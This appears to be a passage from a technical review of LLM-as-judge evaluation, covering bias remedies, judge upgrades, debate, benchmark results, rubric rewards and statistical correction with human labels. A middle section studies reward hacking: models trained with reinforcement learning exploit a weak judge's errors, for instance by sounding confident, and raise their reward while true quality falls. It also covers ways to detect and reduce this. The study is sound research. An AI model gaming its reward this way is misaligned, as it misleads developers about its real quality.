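UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers* describes a similar method, in which checks that need little compute run first and a response goes to the next check only if it hasn't earned full marks. For instance, a program can accept answers that exactly match the reference, leaving a language model to grade the rest. If the program accepts 200 of 500 answers, the model grades only 300. This works well because an answer that exactly matches the reference is rarely wrong. With two LLM judges in sequence, though, a response passes if either approves it. If each judge independently accepts 20% of wrong answers, the sequence accepts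 36%.

### Which additions help

Soumik compared several remedies for judge bias on the same 400 MT-Bench comparisons. The position swap used two calls. The rubric had five general criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, which the judge scored in the same call as its verdict. A third remedy told the judge to reason step by step, and a combined version used the rubric, the reasoning and the swap in two calls. These are the percentages of verdicts that matched the human label, with ties counted:

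| Judge | Baseline | Position swap | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best result, at about $0.001 per comparison. Claude with the same combined method cost about $0.015. This shows that a cheap judge can compete with a more expensive one, but Flash's lead of 1.5 points is only six comparisons, too few to show that it is the better judge. Nothing helped GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro by more than 1.5 points. The study couldn't reliably detect gains smaller than about four or five points, so small benefits are still possible.

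The table contains 20 comparisons with the baseline, so about one would look statistically significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. After Soumik corrected for this, the combined method's gains for Claude and Flash remained significant in both of the study's tests. Soumik reports three surviving gains in some places and two in others because Claude's gain from reasoning alone passes the corrected threshold in a regression but not in a simpler paired test.

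Some of Flash's improvement probably came from calling more ties. People had labelled 97 of the 400 comparisons as ties, but Flash called only 17 ties without a remedy and 65 with the combined method. Calling more ties can't explain Claude's improvement, because its ties fell from 98 to 50.

The position swap did worse on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one response is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal, so every tie counts as an error. The swap lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 83.5% to 76.0%. Reasoning alone raised Claude's from 74.0% to 87.0%. An evaluator who knows that one response must be right may do better with reasoning than with a rule that turns contradictory verdicts into ties.

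Rao and Callison-Burch also found that the same feature can help one judge and hurt another. They tested Autorubric's features on 80 of the CHARM-100 conversations. The default setup shuffles the order of the possible answers and includes three worked examples. The table gives the default accuracy and the change in percentage points under other setups:

| Setup | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 nano | Llama 3.1 8B |
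|---|---|---|---|
| Default accuracy | 60.4% | 51.0% | 19.4% |
| Without shuffling | −0.4 | −4.3 | +4.6 |
| Three or five runs, combined | up to +1.1 | −2.0 to −4.1 | +2.1 to +5.4 |
| Without the bias-reducing features | −3.1 | −2.7 | −0.2 |

One percentage point is about five of the 480 decisions in a single run, so the smaller changes may be noise. Even with its apparent gains from repeated runs, Llama's kappa was still near zero. A majority vote among the three models scored 57.1%, which was worse than Gemini alone and more expensive.

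### When the judge changes

A new judge can change a system's score even if the system's responses stay the same. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, studied this with Qwen3 judges of four sizes and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. They tested six upgrades from one judge to the next, each on three datasets. Only two of the 18 tests showed a statistically significant gain after correction, both for the move from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up. On LLMBar, that upgrade raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. On another dataset, PandaLM, the largest Qwen3 model was no more accurate than the smallest.

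The most accurate judge also depended on the dataset. It was GLM-5.1 on LLMBar, MiniMax-M2.7 on PandaLM and mimo-v2-pro on votes from Chatbot Arena. If a company upgrades its judge and its chatbot's score rises, the chatbot may not have improved. The company can check by having the new judge score the chatbot's old responses too.

Yang and colleagues also tested juries made of repeated samples from one model. On LLMBar, the smallest Qwen3 judge was 46.3% accurate with one sample, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, although five samples cost five times as much as one. The errors of Qwen3 samples had correlations between 0.94 and 0.97, so five samples provided barely more than one effective vote. MiniMax's errors were less correlated, at 0.66 to 0.71, but five samples still provided only about 1.3 effective votes.

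Debate produced much larger changes. When the smallest Qwen3 judge debated GLM-5.1 on LLMBar, accuracy rose by 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict. The next larger Qwen3 model gained 24.3 points with the same partner and reached 89.7%. But GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone, so an evaluator could have used it without the debate.

It's also unclear whether the arguments caused these gains. If the parser couldn't read a judge's first verdict, the program recorded it as A. If it couldn't read a later verdict, the program kept the previous one. Suppose the parser fails on 30% of first-round verdicts, and A is right in half of those cases. If it can read all those judges' later verdicts, and 80% of them are right, overall accuracy rises by nine points even if no judge changed its verdict. Yang and colleagues didn't save the raw outputs or record which verdicts the parser failed to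 read, so they can't separate this effect from gains caused by the arguments.

### What an evaluation report should record

Yang and colleagues propose a minimum set of records for evaluations with LLM judges. Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-FACETS*, likewise argue that such evaluations should report variance and bias alongside the main score. Together with the problems above, their proposals suggest that a report should include:

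- the judge's exact version, settings and prompt
- the number of items, the share of verdicts that the parser could read, and the rules for ties and unreadable verdicts
- how often verdicts change when the responses switch places or one of them gains padding
- the number of judges in a jury and the correlation between their errors
- the raw outputs of a debate and each judge's verdict after every round
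- the order in which the software applies votes, weights and pass marks
- margins of error, and statistical tests that compare judges on the same items and correct for multiple comparisons

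## Hard tasks, training against the judge, and correction with human labels

A better rubric, a larger jury or a different voting rule can't help much when none of the judges can identify the right answer. These choices also don't stop a model trained on a judge's scores from learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. Human labels can correct an average that a judge got wrong, but this rarely saves an evaluator most of the human work.

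### Recognising the right answer to a hard question

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests judges on college-level exam questions, logic puzzles, competition maths and programming problems, all with checkable answers. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and a program and a second model marked the attempts. The researchers kept questions with at least one right and one wrong attempt and, for each, paired a right attempt with a wrong one, which gave 350 pairs. Because the same model wrote both responses, a judge can't rely on differences in style between models.

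The judge compares each pair of responses twice, once in each order. It scores a point if it picks the right response both times, or picks it once and calls a tie the other time. A judge that guessed at random each time and never called a tie would score 25%. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 56.6%.

The best judges now do far better. These are the shares of correct verdicts that Norman and colleagues found in spring 2026:

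| Judge | JudgeBench |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 86.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% |

GPT-4o scores ten points higher than in 2024 mainly because the scoring is different. The new figures seem to leave out pairs that the judge called a tie, since the kappas are lower than these percentages would imply. If ties counted as errors, Gemini would score about 92% and Opus about 94%. But Norman and colleagues suppressed the models' built-in reasoning, which may have lowered some scores.

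JudgeBench is therefore nearly solved, but its difficulty depends on which model wrote the responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on pairs of GPT-4o responses and 44.8% on pairs that Tan and colleagues built from its own responses. Gemini's 96% shows that a 2026 model can spot a 2024 model's mistakes, but not how well Gemini would judge questions it sometimes gets wrong itself.

Tan and colleagues also had four models solve the questions instead of judging the answers. Overall, three of the four had solving and judging scores within about two points of each other. But all four were better at writing programs than at judging them, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scoring 88.1% as a solver and 64.3% as a judge. In maths, all four were better at judging than at solving. The test included only 42 programming pairs and 56 maths pairs, and current models may show a different pattern.

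### When evidence helps more than extra judges

Code that can be run doesn't need a judge's opinion. In Shu's experiment, running a fifth of the available tests identified correct code more accurately than seven judges did. A survey, *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), describes an ordinary judge as a function of the response and a fixed context, and contrasts it with evaluators that reach a verdict through explicit checks. A reference answer, a calculation or a test result adds new information, whereas extra judges share the same context.

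This kind of evidence is most useful when the answer can be looked up, calculated or run, and when the judges are likely to be wrong together. The evidence has to be good, since a poor search tool made Zhou and Lin's jury reject many true claims. Writing its own reference can keep a judge from being misled by a response, but it can't supply knowledge the judge lacks. When the judge is grading an essay's style, there may be nothing to look up, so a clearer rubric or more human ratings would probably help more.

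### Using a rubric as a reward

Developers also use judges to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a prompt, receives a score, called the reward, for each, and becomes more likely to write responses like the high-scoring ones. A program can compute the reward for maths or coding tasks, but for medical advice or an explanation of a research topic, developers often use an LLM judge with a rubric.

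A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the responses to one prompt with each other:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four responses receive rewards of 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7. Their advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, so training favours the last response and discourages the first. If a lenient judge added 0.1 to every score, the advantages would stay the same. But if the judge added 0.3 to only the first score because of that response's confident tone, the response would be above the average, and the model would learn to sound confident.

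Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science questions. A stronger model wrote a rubric for each question, usually from a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini scored 16 responses per question. In one version, the judge scored each criterion separately, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met, much as in Autorubric. In the other, which did best overall, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one mark out of ten. Compared with training on marks given without a rubric or reference, this second version raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

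A smaller experiment trained models on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

| What the judge received in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Response only | 23.9% |
| Response and reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

The reference answer seems to matter about as much as the rubric. A rubric written without a reference answer did only 0.3 points better than giving the judge the reference directly, although Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric method as significantly better.

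GPT-4o-mini judged the responses both in training and in the HealthBench test, so the trained models may have learned to write responses that this particular judge scores highly. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more convincing, because those questions have fixed answers.

### When the score rises and quality doesn't

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the score by increasing bias while true quality stays the same or falls.

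Even without training, selecting responses by score favours those the judge overrates. Suppose quality and the judge's error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. If we pick the highest-scoring of 16 responses, its score will be about 2.5 standard deviations of quality above average, but only half of that advantage is quality and the rest is error. Quality still improves in this example, but training can do more damage because it teaches the model to produce more of the features that cause the errors. Automatic judges have given high scores to responses with no useful content, even with length control.

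Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by comparing a training judge with three stronger judges that were not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The three agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three stronger judges rejected.

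With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Some increase might be expected as a model runs out of real improvements, because random errors would then account for more of the new credits. But the HealthBench scores also diverged. The model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other model was still improving at the end.

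The two training judges made the same kinds of mistakes, but the weaker one made about seven times as many. They gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, for a claim the response never stated, or for a statement on the right topic that didn't make the required point. Splitting compound criteria might reduce the first kind, which made up 36% of the errors.

A stronger judge can't fix a rubric that leaves something out. Even with gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while strong judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The judges without the rubric may have been wrong, but the usual preference for long answers doesn't explain their choice, because the trained model's gains were associated with longer responses.

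Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same divergence in Qwen3 models. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token, checked the responses every 20 steps. As a remedy, they tested ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion isn't rewarded every time. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria to keep the comparison fair.

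The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model. Claude gave the peak and late scores, on test sets that differ from the training data. Late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600, and the training reward is GPT-4o-mini's score over the same steps.

| Criteria ignored | Medicine: peak | Medicine: late | Medicine: training reward | Science: peak | Science: late | Science: training reward |
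|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 98.0 | 67.5 | 50.4 | 94.8 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 97.8 | 69.4 | 56.8 | 96.3 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 97.6 | 69.8 | 57.4 | 95.7 |

A developer who saw only the training rewards would think all six runs had gone well. Yang and colleagues point out that if Claude were just stricter by a fixed amount, its scores would be lower throughout but would not fall while GPT-4o-mini's rose. Ignoring criteria reduced the decline but did not prevent it. On science questions, stopping near step 200 would have given a better model than continuing to step 600 with this remedy, but the developer would need a second judge or another warning sign to know when to stop.

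Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a warning sign that takes less compute. They have the trained model write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how likely it would be to write the same responses without the rubric. As the model learns the rubric's requirements, including the rubric in the prompt makes less difference. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' scores. It would probably not reveal gaps in the rubric, since the rubric itself is the standard.

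Using several training judges can help, but simple averaging may not. In *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model with five different judges and found that the results varied substantially. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best individual judge. A method that gave confident judges more weight and discarded responses on which the judges strongly disagreed beat every individual judge on both HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond. However, judges' errors are often correlated, so the judges may all reward the same trick, and a filter based on disagreement would not remove responses that use it.

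### Correcting an average with human labels

When a judge's errors don't cancel out, collecting more verdicts only makes the wrong average more precise. In an extreme case, these errors can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and we score other models by how often they agree with it. Model A gets the same 80 right and five more, so it agrees with the judge on 95. Model B gets the same 80 right and ten more, so it agrees on only 90 and scores lower than A despite being more accurate.

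Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to estimate the judge's average error and subtract it. Suppose a judge gives a model an average score of 0.78 on 10,000 items. On another 200 items, chosen at random from the same source, the judge's average is 0.80 and people's is 0.71. The judge is 0.09 too generous on the labelled items, so the corrected estimate is

0.78 + (0.71 − 0.80) = 0.69

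Its uncertainty has two parts:

variance = Var(judge) / N + Var(human − judge) / n

*N* is the number of items with only a judge's score, and *n* is the number of labelled items. To see how large each part is, suppose every score is a pass or a fail and the 200 labelled items divide like this:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 136 | 6 |
| Human fails | 24 | 34 |

The 95% margin of error is then about 0.053. The 200 human labels alone would give 0.71 with a margin of 0.063, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts improve the precision only modestly. Judging a million items would reduce the margin only to 0.052, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels. The uncorrected score of 0.78 has a margin of just 0.008, but that margin doesn't account for the judge's bias.

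The benefit of the correction depends on how much the gap between judge and human varies from item to item. If a judge were exactly 0.09 too high every time, even a few labels would make it easy to correct. In this example, the correction makes 200 human labels as useful as 283 would be without it. A refined version mixes the corrected estimate with the plain human average in the best proportion, which raises the equivalent number of labels to about 319.

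Evaluators can't simply reuse the correction for another model, because the judge may be more generous to some models than others. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, note that such methods need human labels for each new model and benchmark. They also found that, given enough items, a judge's average scores rank models correctly without any labels if scores have only two levels and the judge is better than chance and has the same error rates for every model. With three or more levels, these assumptions are not enough, however many judges there are, because different patterns of judging error can produce the same scores but imply different rankings.

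*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate instead of subtracting an average gap. In the example, the judge passes 95.8% of the responses that people pass and 41.4% of those they fail. The simplest calculation of this kind gives (0.78 − 0.414) / (0.958 − 0.414), or 0.67. This differs from the estimate made by subtracting the average gap because that method assumes the gap is the same on the unlabelled items, while this one assumes the error rates are the same.

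### Why the saving is limited

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how many human labels such a correction can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones, a correction can make each label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, however many items the judge scores. They then showed that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it evaluates. Each label is then worth at most two, so an evaluator who would otherwise need 1,000 labels still needs at least 500.

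For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are also right on 90. The judge makes as many mistakes as the model, so its mistakes can easily hide the model's. If the judge catches all ten wrong answers but also rejects ten right ones, half its rejections are false. Then ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge.

The theorem assumes that:

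- true scores and judge verdicts are both right or wrong, with no partial credit
- labelled items are a random sample
- the correction is unbiased and uses only the scores, not the content of the prompts
- the judge's agreement with the true scores is no higher than the model's own score

The last assumption is plausible when a new model is better than any available judge and judging is as hard as answering. It can fail when answers are easy to check, when a specialised judge has plenty of training data, or when a strong judge evaluates a weak model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four.

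The assumption also often fails in pairwise comparisons, where the model's score is its win rate. A model that wins half its comparisons scores 50%, while a judge may agree with people on 80% of them. The theorem's limit of two then doesn't apply, but the savings can still be small. Dorner and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts less than doubled the value of each human label for all six MT-Bench models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the value more than doubled only when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

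Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the number of labels needed fell by slightly more than a factor of two for Llama 3 70B, but by less than a factor of two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge. Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for probabilistic verdicts, but only for prediction-powered inference, so another method might do better. In their tests, dividing items into groups to choose which ones to label rarely saved more than half of the labels.

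### When the human labels are unreliable

Every correction treats the human labels as the truth. If labelers make random mistakes that cancel out, the corrected average is still right but less precise. If labelers are consistently too generous by 0.05, the estimate of 0.69 should be 0.64, and collecting more labels of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

People are most likely to make consistent mistakes on hard tasks. Tan and colleagues argue that crowdworkers who can't check a proof or a program may choose the longer or more plausible answer. The limit on savings also applies when crowdworkers replace the LLM judge and experts provide the true scores. If the crowdworkers' majority vote is less accurate than the model being evaluated, using it can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half. For such tasks, a few labels from experts or a program are probably more useful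 than many guesses from crowdworkers.

Even expert labels may not be reproducible. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions, warns that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers, and that an organisation loses access to its experts over time. An evaluator who later adds a new model may therefore have to rely on labels from different people, and differences between the two groups could be mistaken for differences between the models.

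Having several people label each item shows how much they disagree. For a fixed number of labels, labeling 200 items once is usually more precise than labeling 100 items twice, but the evaluator then can't tell disagreement from error. One compromise is to label most items once and a random subset several times. Where people still disagree after discussing the evidence, there may be no single true score to correct towards. The evaluator then has to decide whose judgment the score should represent, as with the news summaries that experts and crowdworkers rated so differently in Narayanan's study.
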